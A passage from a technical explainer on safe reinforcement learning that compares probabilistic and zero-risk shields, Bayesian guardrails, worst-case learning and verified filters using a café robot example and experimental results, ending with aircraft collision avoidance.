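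But an agent can be useful and very safe without obeying a zero-risk rule. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance per metre of dropping the glass. On 50-metre deliveries, it would break about one glass in 20,000. The shield blocks even the first metre because the glass might break there, so the robot never delivers anything. The shield is still maximally permissive, because only policies that don't carry the glass meet the rule.

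### Limiting how much an action raises the risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, point out that a policy satisfying a zero-risk rule may not exist. Their alternative, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. Let $v(s,a)$ be the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shield allows the action if

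$$\delta \cdot v(s,a) \le \min_{a'} v(s,a')$$

where the designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. At 0.5, it allows any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk, and at 0 it allows everything.

Setting the risk limit as a multiple of the lowest achievable risk works badly when that risk is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. With the ramp open, the shield blocks the stairs for every $\delta$ above 0, just as a classical shield would. If the café accepts one broken glass in 100 and taking the stairs breaks exactly that many, every policy meets the café's standard, but the shield still blocks the stairs.

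When the lowest achievable risk is above zero, a δ-shield can make the opposite mistake. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two choices and then takes a final step that causes harm 10% of the time. At each choice, it can continue safely or take an action that adds a 10% chance of immediate harm. The risk threshold for the whole run is 20%.

| Risky actions taken | Probability of harm |
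|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One, at either choice | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.271 |

Either risky action is acceptable alone, but taking both breaks the limit. A δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both because, at each choice, the lowest achievable risk after the risky action is 0.19, which is less than twice 0.1. This calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from then on, but the shield doesn't enforce that.

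Limiting the increase in risk instead of the ratio doesn't solve this. If the shield lets each action raise the risk by as much as 1 percentage point, an agent that takes 50 such actions can cause harm in about 40% of runs.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability. They consider a stricter shield that would allow an action only if the risk stayed below a fixed threshold even when the worst possible decisions followed. They warn that this could leave the agent with no permitted action. In the café, if the robot is able to throw a glass on the floor, that is the worst decision it could make after picking one up, so the stricter shield would stop it from picking up glasses at all.

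One remedy for excessive caution is to loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress and tighten it again once progress resumes. This can get a stuck agent moving, but the total risk then depends on how often the agent gets stuck.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk below a threshold and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed below it anyway. The classical shield does both for a threshold of zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield can do both.

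Their example uses a threshold of 0.5. In the café version, a coin toss sends the robot to either the garden or the cellar. In both places it can walk, which is always safe, or run, which always breaks the glass.

| In the garden | In the cellar | Probability of a broken glass | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Walk | 0 | Yes |
| Run | Walk | 0.5 | Yes |
| Walk | Run | 0.5 | Yes |
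| Run | Run | 1 | No |

In this example, any shield that enforces the threshold also blocks some policy that meets it. Suppose the coin sends the robot to the garden and the robot proposes to run. If the shield blocks the run, it interferes with a robot that would have walked in the cellar and so stayed within the threshold. If the shield allows the run, it must block running in the cellar, because otherwise a robot that runs in both places would break every glass. But then it interferes with a robot that runs only in the cellar, which is also within the threshold.

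A policy's risk depends on what the agent would do in every situation, but a shield observes only the situations that arise. On a day when the robot is in the garden, the shield has no evidence of how the robot would behave in the cellar. An inspector who could read the robot's whole policy in advance could accept the first three policies and reject the fourth, but this is rarely practical when a large neural network controls the agent.

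A threshold of zero avoids the conflict because there is no allowed risk to divide between the two places. Running in the garden is unacceptable whatever the robot does in the cellar. With a positive threshold, risks in both places count toward the same limit, and a shield has to divide the allowed risk between them before the agent it will filter is known.

The proof also works for thresholds much lower than 0.5. For a threshold of 0.01, suppose half a percent of runs end in harm whatever the agent does, and another 1% reach the coin toss. The total risk is then at most 0.01 exactly when the risk after the toss is at most 0.5, so the same argument applies.

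The theorem shows only that such problems exist. It doesn't establish how much a good shield must block in a typical task, and in some tasks it may need to block very little.

### Dividing up the risk

A shield that can't allow every acceptable policy has to assume something about the situations it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the current run, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. In the coin-toss example, running in the garden adds 0.5, which exactly meets the threshold, so the shield allows it. The same calculation allows running on a cellar day. The shield never blocks a policy that meets the threshold, but it also lets a robot that always runs break every glass.

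A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. On a garden day it assumes a broken glass in the cellar, so it blocks running in the garden. On a cellar day it assumes a broken glass in the garden, so it blocks running in the cellar. The robot therefore always walks, which keeps it within the risk threshold but uses none of the permitted risk.

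Between these two are shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated. A saturated shield stays within the threshold but can't allow any further policy without exceeding it. The researchers prove that at least one always exists. One such shield allows running only in the garden, and another only in the cellar. A third lets the robot run with a probability of up to one half in each place. None of these three is more permissive than the others, so somebody has to decide where running is most useful.

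Heck and colleagues start with the classical shield and decide which other actions to permit by going through a log of the agent's behaviour. For each logged action, together with the history that led to it, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that action. They add the action to the permitted list only if this risk is within the threshold.

Which actions the shield blocks depends on the order of the log. If running in the garden comes first, the shield allows it and must then block running in the cellar. A log full of pointless risks could therefore use up the budget before any useful ones appear.

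The shield can also learn while the agent is working, but it may update only between runs. Suppose the café updated it in the middle of a run. On a garden day, the updated shield would permit running in the garden, and on a cellar day it would permit running in the cellar. Each update would be within the threshold, but a robot that always ran would still break a glass every time.

### What the shields allowed in four tasks

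Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated tasks. One is a corridor of 15 cells, some of them slippery, with a pit to avoid. Another is a power-management problem where a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries, with about 1,900 and 87,000 states, where the drone can crash into other drones.

Each task had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and a random agent. The researchers measured the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed over the first 50 steps. They built the log-based shields from one million steps of each agent's behaviour.

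The results for the classical shield and the log-based shield were as follows. The second column gives the probability of harm with no shield.

| Task and agent | Risk with no shield | Allowed by classical shield | Allowed by log-based shield, threshold 0.05 | Allowed by log-based shield, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| Corridor, timid | 0.125 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 99.7% |
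| Corridor, random | 0.733 | 11.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
| Power, greedy | 0.479 | 77.1% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Power, timid | 0.063 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Power, random | 0.131 | 79.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.240 | 20.7% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Small drone task, timid | 0.014 | 55.4% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Small drone task, random | 0.962 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.912 | 16.0% | 25.6% | 74.3% |
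| Large drone task, timid | 0.016 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Large drone task, random | About 1 | 76.2% | 76.5% | 76.6% |

The classical shield blocked more than half of the actions in 5 of the 12 rows. It was most restrictive in the corridor, where it allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's actions, or about one in a run of 50.

A developer who relaxes a zero-risk rule slightly may gain nothing. For the greedy agent in the corridor, the log-based shield was no more permissive than the classical one at a risk threshold of 0.05, but it allowed 20.2% of actions at 0.1 and 96.8% at 0.2. This is probably because the agent's first useful risky move adds more than 5 percentage points of risk, so a threshold of 0.05 rules it out.

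At the threshold of 0.2, the greedy agent's actual risk was 0.125, the same as with no shield. The agent was already within the threshold, so an ideal filter would have blocked none of its actions. The log-based shield still blocked 3.2% of them, probably because new runs contained histories that weren't in the log.

Missing data explains some of the other blocked actions too. In the small drone task, the log-based shield allowed the random agent 72.2% of its actions at every risk threshold, and the risk stayed at about zero even when the threshold was 0.2. A random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, so a log of its past runs gives little information about the next one. A simpler shield that uses only the current state allowed 81.2% at the same threshold, with a risk of 0.027. But for the greedy agent in the large drone task, using only the current state reduced the share of allowed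 actions from 74.3% to 16%.

The log-based shield kept its guarantee throughout, but a shield that limited only how much each action added to the risk exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and threshold. In the power task, this second shield allowed every action of the greedy agent even at a threshold of 0.01, and the agent reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs. The second shield sometimes did better than the log-based one. In the large drone task, at a threshold of 0.2, it allowed the greedy agent 91.5% of its actions, compared with 74.3% for the log-based shield. Its risk was 0.139, which was within the limit, though its design did not guarantee this.

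The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same share of actions as the classical shield in every task. The optimistic shield often allowed every action. With an optimistic shield at a threshold of 0.05, the random agent in the corridor fell into the pit in 73% of runs, about as often as with no shield.

The version that learns between runs handled at least 700 proposed actions per second, so computing time was not much of an obstacle at this scale. In most cases it was about as permissive as the shield built from logs. But all four tasks are small, and the researchers knew the exact probabilities. Every task also had a policy with zero risk, so the results don't cover problems without one, like the café with a closed ramp and a glass that has to be delivered.

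### Why the share of allowed actions isn't performance

The timid agent in the power task kept 98.1% of its actions under a zero-risk rule, so the shield blocked about one action per 50-action run. Whether this matters depends on which action was blocked. For example, a café robot might spend 49 steps turning, waiting and opening doors, and one step going down the stairs. If the ramp is closed, a shield that blocks only the stairs prevents every delivery, even though it allows 98% of the robot's actions.

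A low share can also exaggerate the loss. If the shield blocks the stairs but leaves the ramp open, the robot can still deliver the glass, and if the two routes are equally fast, it loses no performance. The share may also count the same obstacle many times. If the robot tries to take the stairs 50 times and the shield blocks every attempt, those 50 blocked actions represent one lost route.

The share of actions a shield allows depends on the agent as well as the shield. In the power task, the same classical shield allowed 98.1% of the timid agent's actions and 77.1% of the greedy agent's, because the timid agent proposed fewer risky ones. A developer could raise the share without improving the shield by training the agent to propose fewer risky actions.

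Heck and colleagues report the risk and the share of actions allowed, but not the rewards that the shielded agents earned, so their results don't show how blocking actions affected performance. An agent trained with a shield may learn to adapt to its restrictions, or even benefit from them. In Jansen and colleagues' PAC-MAN experiments, the shield raised average scores during training by keeping the player alive.

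During training, a shield may reject an agent's action and substitute another. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that many learning algorithms then update the agent as though it had chosen the substitute itself. As a result, the agent may settle on a poor policy even if the shield classifies every action correctly.

They propose a softer filter that changes how often the agent takes each action. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$, the filtered probability is

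$$\pi^+(a|s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)}\,\pi(a|s)$$

where the denominator is the average safety of the agent's choices in that state. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. In one of their examples, a car that accelerates has a 28% chance of staying safe, because there is probably an obstacle ahead. If the car chose equally between accelerating and braking, and braking were always safe, the filter would reduce accelerating from 50% to about 22%.

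For the café robot choosing equally between the ramp and the stairs, the filter would reduce the probability of taking the stairs only from 50% to 49.7%. This preserves useful actions with tiny risks, but the filter also sets no limit on the total risk. Yang and colleagues prove only that the filtered policy is at least as safe in each state as the original one, according to the safety model.

### When nobody knows the true risks

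A shield with the wrong probabilities can allow too many actions or too few. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a filter, called a guardrail, for an agent whose true environment is unknown. The guardrail starts with a set of theories that each predict how likely an action is to cause harm. As data comes in, it updates each theory's posterior probability, which is the probability that the theory is true given the data.

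Suppose there are two theories about how often the café's robot stumbles on the stairs. One predicts 1% of trips and has a posterior probability of 0.9. The other predicts 20% and has a posterior probability of 0.1. The weighted average risk is 2.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the stairs if it used the average. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is four times the limit.

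Bengio and colleagues therefore base the decision on a cautious theory that is still plausible. Their first method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the risk of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. For the stairs, the products are 0.009 and 0.02, so the guardrail uses a risk of 20% and blocks the action. They prove that, after enough data, the chosen prediction is at least as high as the true risk. The proof requires independent observations from a fixed source and a collection of theories that includes the true one. It doesn't establish how much data is enough.

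The second method does not assume that observations are independent, because an agent's own actions affect what it observes. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If the true theory has prior probability $p$ and $\alpha$ is less than $\eta p$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the true risk stays at or below this estimate at every step.

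A smaller $\alpha$ gives a stronger guarantee but keeps more improbable theories, and a single theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action. If the stairs are safe, the café loses every delivery that would have used them. Under the first method, four safe trips would be enough to change the decision, but the guardrail blocks those trips, so somebody else would have to supply the data. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

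They tested both methods on a simulated machine with 10 levers. Each lever has a random selection of 10 features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn a point. The agent knows each lever's features but has to learn the rule from noisy rewards, so it starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally likely theories. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The levers with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which the researchers intended as a model of the conflict between profit and safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

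With $\alpha$ close to 0, the second method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Rewards rose at first as the guardrail became more permissive. But when the guardrail allowed a harm probability of up to 0.1 per action, rewards began to fall at high values of $\alpha$, because early explosions left the agent too little time to collect anything. The first method was about as conservative as the second with a low $\alpha$. At middle values of $\alpha$, the second method performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the opposite.

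The guardrail is cautious partly because there are so many theories. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability here, $\alpha$ has to be below $0.05/1024$, or about one in 20,000. At that setting, the guardrail initially keeps all 1,024 theories, including one in which every feature earns a point. It then evaluates each lever using the most dangerous theory it can't yet exclude, which is close to the worst-case standard. If it rejects all 10 levers, the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

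Risk accumulated across actions even when the guardrail used the real harm probabilities from the true theory. This "cheating" guardrail still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. An agent that took that risk 25 times in an episode would cause an explosion in about 93% of episodes. Keeping the total risk below 10% for any sequence of 25 actions would require a limit of about 0.4% per action. But that limit would also block a single action with a 1% risk, even if the other 24 had no risk.

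## Measured losses in safe reinforcement learning

The share of blocked actions is a poor measure of lost performance, so researchers also train agents with and without a limit and compare their return and violations. The results depend on the kind of limit, and one of the strictest kinds dates from 1994.

### Learning from the worst outcome

In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. Each new experience moves the estimate a little, so it settles near the average. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, drew attention to the problems of judging policies by their averages. He introduced a variant that looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case total discounted cost. *SQT* (2024) gives its update rule as

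$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big[\,Q(s,a),\ c+\gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $c$ is the cost the agent has just paid, $s'$ is the state it has reached and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The minimum means that the agent will take its best action next. The maximum keeps the old estimate unless the new experience was worse.

Suppose the café robot is carrying the glass, and the penalty is 1 point for taking the stairs, 5 for taking the ramp, and another 100 for breaking the glass. If the estimates start at 0 and the robot tries each route once without an accident, they become 1 for the stairs and 5 for the ramp, so the robot chooses the stairs. The first time it stumbles there, the estimate for the stairs rises to 101. Later successful trips can't lower it, so the robot takes the ramp from then on. If the robot stumbled on 1 trip in 100, the ordinary Q-learning estimate for the stairs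 would settle at about 2, and the robot would keep using them.

How often the robot stumbles affects only how long it takes to find out that it can. If it stumbles on 1 trip in 100, it has a 37% chance of making 100 trips without stumbling. If it stumbles on one trip in a million, it might work for years before the first stumble, but the estimate would then jump to the same 101. A single false report of a broken glass from a faulty sensor would have the same effect.

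The robot treats the stairs as safe until it first stumbles, so this kind of learning doesn't prevent the accident it learns from. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for a related algorithm that uses rewards instead of costs. That algorithm bases each estimate on the worst next state seen so far. The estimate is never below the true worst-case value, and it can only fall as the agent sees more outcomes.

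Later researchers mostly judged the criterion too severe. The abstract of *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls it "typically too restrictive". According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. He tested a milder rule, which assumes that at each future step the agent has some probability of taking its worst action instead of its best.

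### Penalties, caps and filters

A simpler way to make a learning agent safer is to deduct points for unsafe events. This discourages unsafe events but sets no limit on them, so the café robot still takes the stairs if the penalty for a broken glass is 300 points.

A developer can instead cap the average cost, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei did in Safety Gym, their 2019 benchmark. If a run has a cost of 1 when the glass breaks and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability that the glass breaks, so a cap of 0.01 is a probabilistic standard that allows at most a one in a hundred chance of breakage. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* starts from the probability instead. It defines risk as the probability of entering an error state, then rewrites that probability as a cumulative return so that a learning algorithm can handle it.

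A cap on the average number of unsafe steps per run also allows large differences between runs. An agent that averages 10 unsafe steps per run may have none in nine runs and 100 in the tenth.

In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian kept only about a quarter of the unrestricted agent's return, but it was trained to meet a limit that permits some unsafe events. The results therefore don't measure how much return an agent must give up to guarantee safety. A guarantee on the same tasks might reduce return further, and a better algorithm might have lost less under the same limit.

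A cap on every run would rule out the run with 100 unsafe steps. The commuter who must always arrive within 60 minutes has this kind of limit, and a planner can enforce it because its model includes how long each journey can take. A learning algorithm without a model can only check the runs it has sampled, and 1,000 runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

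When the limit is zero, a cap on average cost requires the same thing as a cap on the cost of every run. Costs can't be negative, so the average is zero only if every run with a nonzero probability has zero cost. A developer can therefore state a zero-risk standard as a cap on average cost, but still needs a model to prove that the agent meets it.

A verified filter, such as the classical shield, uses a model of the world to block every action it can't prove safe. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that do this both during and after training. They class penalties and caps on average cost as soft constraints, because the agent can still take any action while it learns. Soft constraints need no model of the world, so they are useful where unsafe actions do little damage.

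### Three sources of a gap

If an agent with a verified filter earns less than one without, the standard is only one possible reason. Let $R_{\text{free}}$ be the best return that any policy could earn without a limit, and $R_{\text{std}}$ the best return of any policy that really meets the standard. Let $R_{\text{model}}$ be the best return of any policy that the filter's model approves, and $R_{\text{agent}}$ what the trained agent earns. Then

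$$R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{agent}}=(R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{std}})+(R_{\text{std}}-R_{\text{model}})+(R_{\text{model}}-R_{\text{agent}})$$

The terms on the right are the losses caused by the standard, by an inaccurate model, and by a learning algorithm that fails to find the best permitted policy. The guarantee makes only the loss from the standard unavoidable.

In the café, the best policy uses the gripper and the stairs and earns 7.65 points. If the standard is that no glass may ever break, the best policy uses the gripper and the ramp and earns 3.75. Suppose the filter's model wrongly assumes that a slip of the gripper can break the glass. The filter then allows only the tray, which reduces the return to 2. If the robot has also learned a pointless detour that loses it a point, it earns 1. The total gap is 6.65 points, of which 3.9 comes from the standard, 1.75 from the model's error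 and 1 from the learning algorithm.

A careful filter usually loses some performance because its model is inexact. Krasowski and colleagues require that the filter never approve an unsafe action, but they let it reject safe ones, because calculating exactly what could happen is often too hard and the filter uses a cautious approximation instead. They warn that if the approximation is too cautious, a self-driving car might stand at the side of the road forever. If the model instead leaves out a danger, the agent may get more reward than any safe policy could, but it isn't safe.

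The part of the loss due to the algorithm isn't specific to worst-case standards. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) analyses how much performance an agent can lose by relying on approximate values, whether it optimises the worst case or the average.

Experiments rarely measure $R_{\text{free}}$. Researchers instead compare the filtered agent with an unrestricted agent they have also trained, which may be far from the best possible. If the café's unrestricted robot has only learned to leave the glass on the counter, it earns 0, and the filtered robot beats it by one point even though the standard lowers the best achievable return by 3.9. A filtered agent that outperforms an unfiltered one therefore doesn't show that the guarantee left the best achievable return unchanged.

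### A drone that has to hover

Krasowski and colleagues tested verified filters on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Every filter used a set of states, computed in advance, from which the drone can always stay safe under any disturbance within a fixed range. A replacement filter swapped an unsafe action for a random safe one, a projection filter swapped it for the closest safe one, and a masking filter let the agent choose only among safe actions.

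The researchers trained agents ten times with each of several standard learning algorithms, then ran the trained agents for 30 episodes. Scores closer to zero are better. The violation figure is probably the share of steps the drone spent in an unsafe state.

| Learning algorithm | Score without filter | Violations without filter | Score with replacement | Score with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
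| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The filtered agents had no violations. In three of the four rows, they also scored far better than the agents without a filter. Better scores are likely in this task because the score falls as the drone moves away from its hovering point, so leaving the safe region also lowers the score. Safety and performance conflict more in other tasks. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car, which arrives earlier if it drives faster but then has more trouble avoiding collisions.

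The row for PPO with discrete actions comes closest to separating the sources of a performance gap. Without a filter, the agent scored −0.11 and had no violations. With the replacement filter, which almost never intervened, it scored −0.11 again. With the projection filter, it scored −0.44. Both filters used the same safe set, and the replacement result shows that an agent can score −0.11 without leaving it, so the 0.33-point drop came from how the agent learned, not from the safety standard.

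What the agent learns from a blocked action can matter as much as the choice of filter. The projection results in the table come from agents whose training data listed the filter's substitute as the agent's own action. The replacement results come from agents that lost points whenever the filter intervened, though the scores don't include this deduction. Krasowski and colleagues also trained PPO with the replacement filter and listed the substitutes. With discrete actions, the score fell from −0.11 to −0.42, and the filter intervened on 82% of steps. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, which isn't true of actions the filter chose.

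Some filtered agents scored better than −0.11. With DQN, another common algorithm, the best of them scored −0.05 without a violation, so the standard allows a score at least that high. Nobody computed the best score without a limit, so it is unknown how much the standard itself lowers the best score, though the loss is probably small in this task.

The researchers also tested agents on balancing a pendulum. Most filtered agents scored about −0.07, roughly the same as unfiltered ones, but one PPO agent with projection scored −1.14. It too had learned from the substitute actions as if they were its own.

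Both tasks are small and have a safe policy from the start. They can't show how much a guarantee reduces performance when the only safe option is to stay on the ground.

### When shields raised the score

Jansen and colleagues found that agents with a shield outperformed agents without one in both case studies. In PAC-MAN, the player earns 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. The game ends when the player collects every dot, which adds 500 points, or when a ghost catches the player, which deducts 500. The results below are averages over 300 games of training.

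| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the other case study, a forklift collects packages in a warehouse and must not collide with other forklifts. Without a shield, it scored −186 and completed 16% of its runs. With a shield at the eight crossings closest to the exit, it scored 420 and completed 71%.

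These are large gains, but the shield didn't guarantee safety. It was a δ-shield with a horizon of only 10 steps, which was too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Since a game ends only with a win or a capture, a ghost still caught the shielded player in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest.

Much of the improvement also comes from counting safety in the score. In the smallest maze, the shield raised the score by 895 points. About 800 of these came from the win bonus and the penalty for being caught, because the player's win rate rose by 80 percentage points. In the largest maze, the win rate didn't change, and the 469-point gain came from collecting more dots before a ghost caught the player.

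The unshielded agents also had little time to learn. Jansen and colleagues measured the scores during training, when an agent without a shield is still learning what ghosts do. A shield gives the agent some of this knowledge in advance. The results are good evidence that a shield helps an inexperienced agent, but they don't show how a shielded agent would compare with a fully trained unshielded one.

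### A zero-risk shield that sped up learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that enforces a zero-risk rule. The agents move around a grid and can't see exactly where they or their opponents are. The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in. It allows an action only if, whatever happens next, the agent can still avoid all bad states and reach its goal with probability 1.

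The researchers trained agents on six tasks with and without the shield. In two further versions, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes had a violation, averaged over the tasks. It covers agents trained with REINFORCE, one of the study's five algorithms.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
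|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without the shield, about one episode in five still ended in a violation after training. The shield prevented every violation, and in several tasks the agent also learned faster. In one of these tasks, the agent must cross a maze of traps. A policy that picks actions at random hits a trap after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, the same policy can't hit a trap and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The unshielded agent therefore learns mostly about traps at first, while the shielded agent starts earning rewards almost immediately.

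An agent can also become overcautious without any safety restrictions. In a task where patrolling robots may catch the agent, the best possible return is 991, but an agent without a shield settled at −100. It had learned to stay in a corner that the robots couldn't reach and never went towards the goal.

The shield made little difference in Evade, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. Carr and colleagues explain that the shield often blocked nothing, and that when it did, the agent usually had another action that was just as good. Many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely, so an agent that took the risk seldom collided. They note that in such cases a shield could reduce performance. A shield also doesn't steer an agent towards its goal. In Evade, a random policy reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it.

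Most of the benefit seems to have come from making a hard learning problem easier. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The algorithm also mattered. In a task where the agent has to intercept a robot, DQN and a variant of it struggled to find the best policy even with the shield.

Gradually removing the shield gave some agents a chance to find any much better policies it had been blocking. Their rewards stayed about the same as those of agents that kept the shield, which suggests that the zero-risk rule reduced reward only slightly in these tasks. This evidence is weak because an agent that already has a good safe policy may never try a risky alternative.

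As with the drone, every task had a policy that met the standard. The shield couldn't have offered its guarantee otherwise.

### When the safety model is wrong

In three games, Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of agent: one using PPO with no safety measures, one with a conventional shield, and one with their softer filter. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps and repeated each experiment five times.

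In a car-racing game where the agent must stay off the grass, the agent with the conventional shield drove onto the grass 18% more often than the agent with no protection, even with perfect sensors. The sensors measured where the grass was but not how fast the car was moving or how far it would slide, so the shield allowed actions that were already too late to be safe. The softer filter used the same sensors but also penalised policies that it rated unsafe, and it reduced violations by 50.2%.

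Across all three games with perfect sensors, the softer filter's return was 0.5% higher than unprotected PPO's and 4.8% higher than the conventional shield's. These figures imply that the conventional shield reduced return by roughly 4% relative to PPO. This loss doesn't show how much return a safety guarantee would sacrifice either, since the shield didn't prevent all violations. Some of the loss may also come from the shield's incomplete model and from the way the agent learned from replaced actions.

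Yang and colleagues also varied how far ahead their softer filter looked in a game similar to PAC-MAN. Both measures below are normalised.

| Steps ahead | Return | Violations | Seconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Looking further ahead improved the return and reduced violations, but each extra step made the calculation several times slower. At four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, which is too slow to keep a ghost from catching the player. A developer may therefore have to use a less accurate model and accept a lower return and more violations.

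## Which standards deployed agents are held to

Most of the agents described so far worked in small simulations, where a failure harmed nobody. Developers of agents that work around aircraft, pedestrians or private files usually apply the worst-case standard to one narrow property, which they guarantee under stated assumptions, and judge the rest of the agent's behavior by how often it goes wrong. Aircraft collision avoidance has the most measurements under both standards.

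### How a collision avoidance system chooses its advice

An airliner's collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic controllers' instructions. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, gives the pilot an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Engineers test these systems by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

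A full worst-case standard would require that no combination of flight paths, pilot reactions and sensor errors could end in a near collision. No system can meet it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) point out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that if two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close, no advisory can keep them apart. A system that had to prevent such situations would need to act much earlier. Aircraft under air traffic control routinely pass 1,000 feet above or below each other. An aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute covers that distance in 12 seconds, so a system that allowed for every possible descent would have to warn pilots on ordinary, safe flights.

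The older system, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), uses handwritten rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and issues an advisory if the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other. To choose a direction, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks whichever leaves more space between the aircraft. It then picks the weakest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation.

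TCAS therefore plans for a single predicted future, as the single-outcome version of FF-Replan did, and changes its advice if events turn out differently. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS advised one crew to climb, but the pilot descended as a controller had instructed. The other crew was descending on the advice of TCAS. Reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules at the time didn't allow it. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this case.

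The newer system, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), treats the problem as a Markov decision process in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot follows advisories after a random delay. A near collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the average future penalty for each advisory in each situation, and stores the results in a table. On board, the system consults the table once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty, averaged over the positions the other aircraft might be in.

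This is the same idea as Kolobov and colleagues' penalty for a dead end. Suppose a near collision costs $C$ and an advisory costs $c$. If the chance of a near collision is $p_0$ without the advisory and $p_1$ with it, then the advisory is worth issuing when

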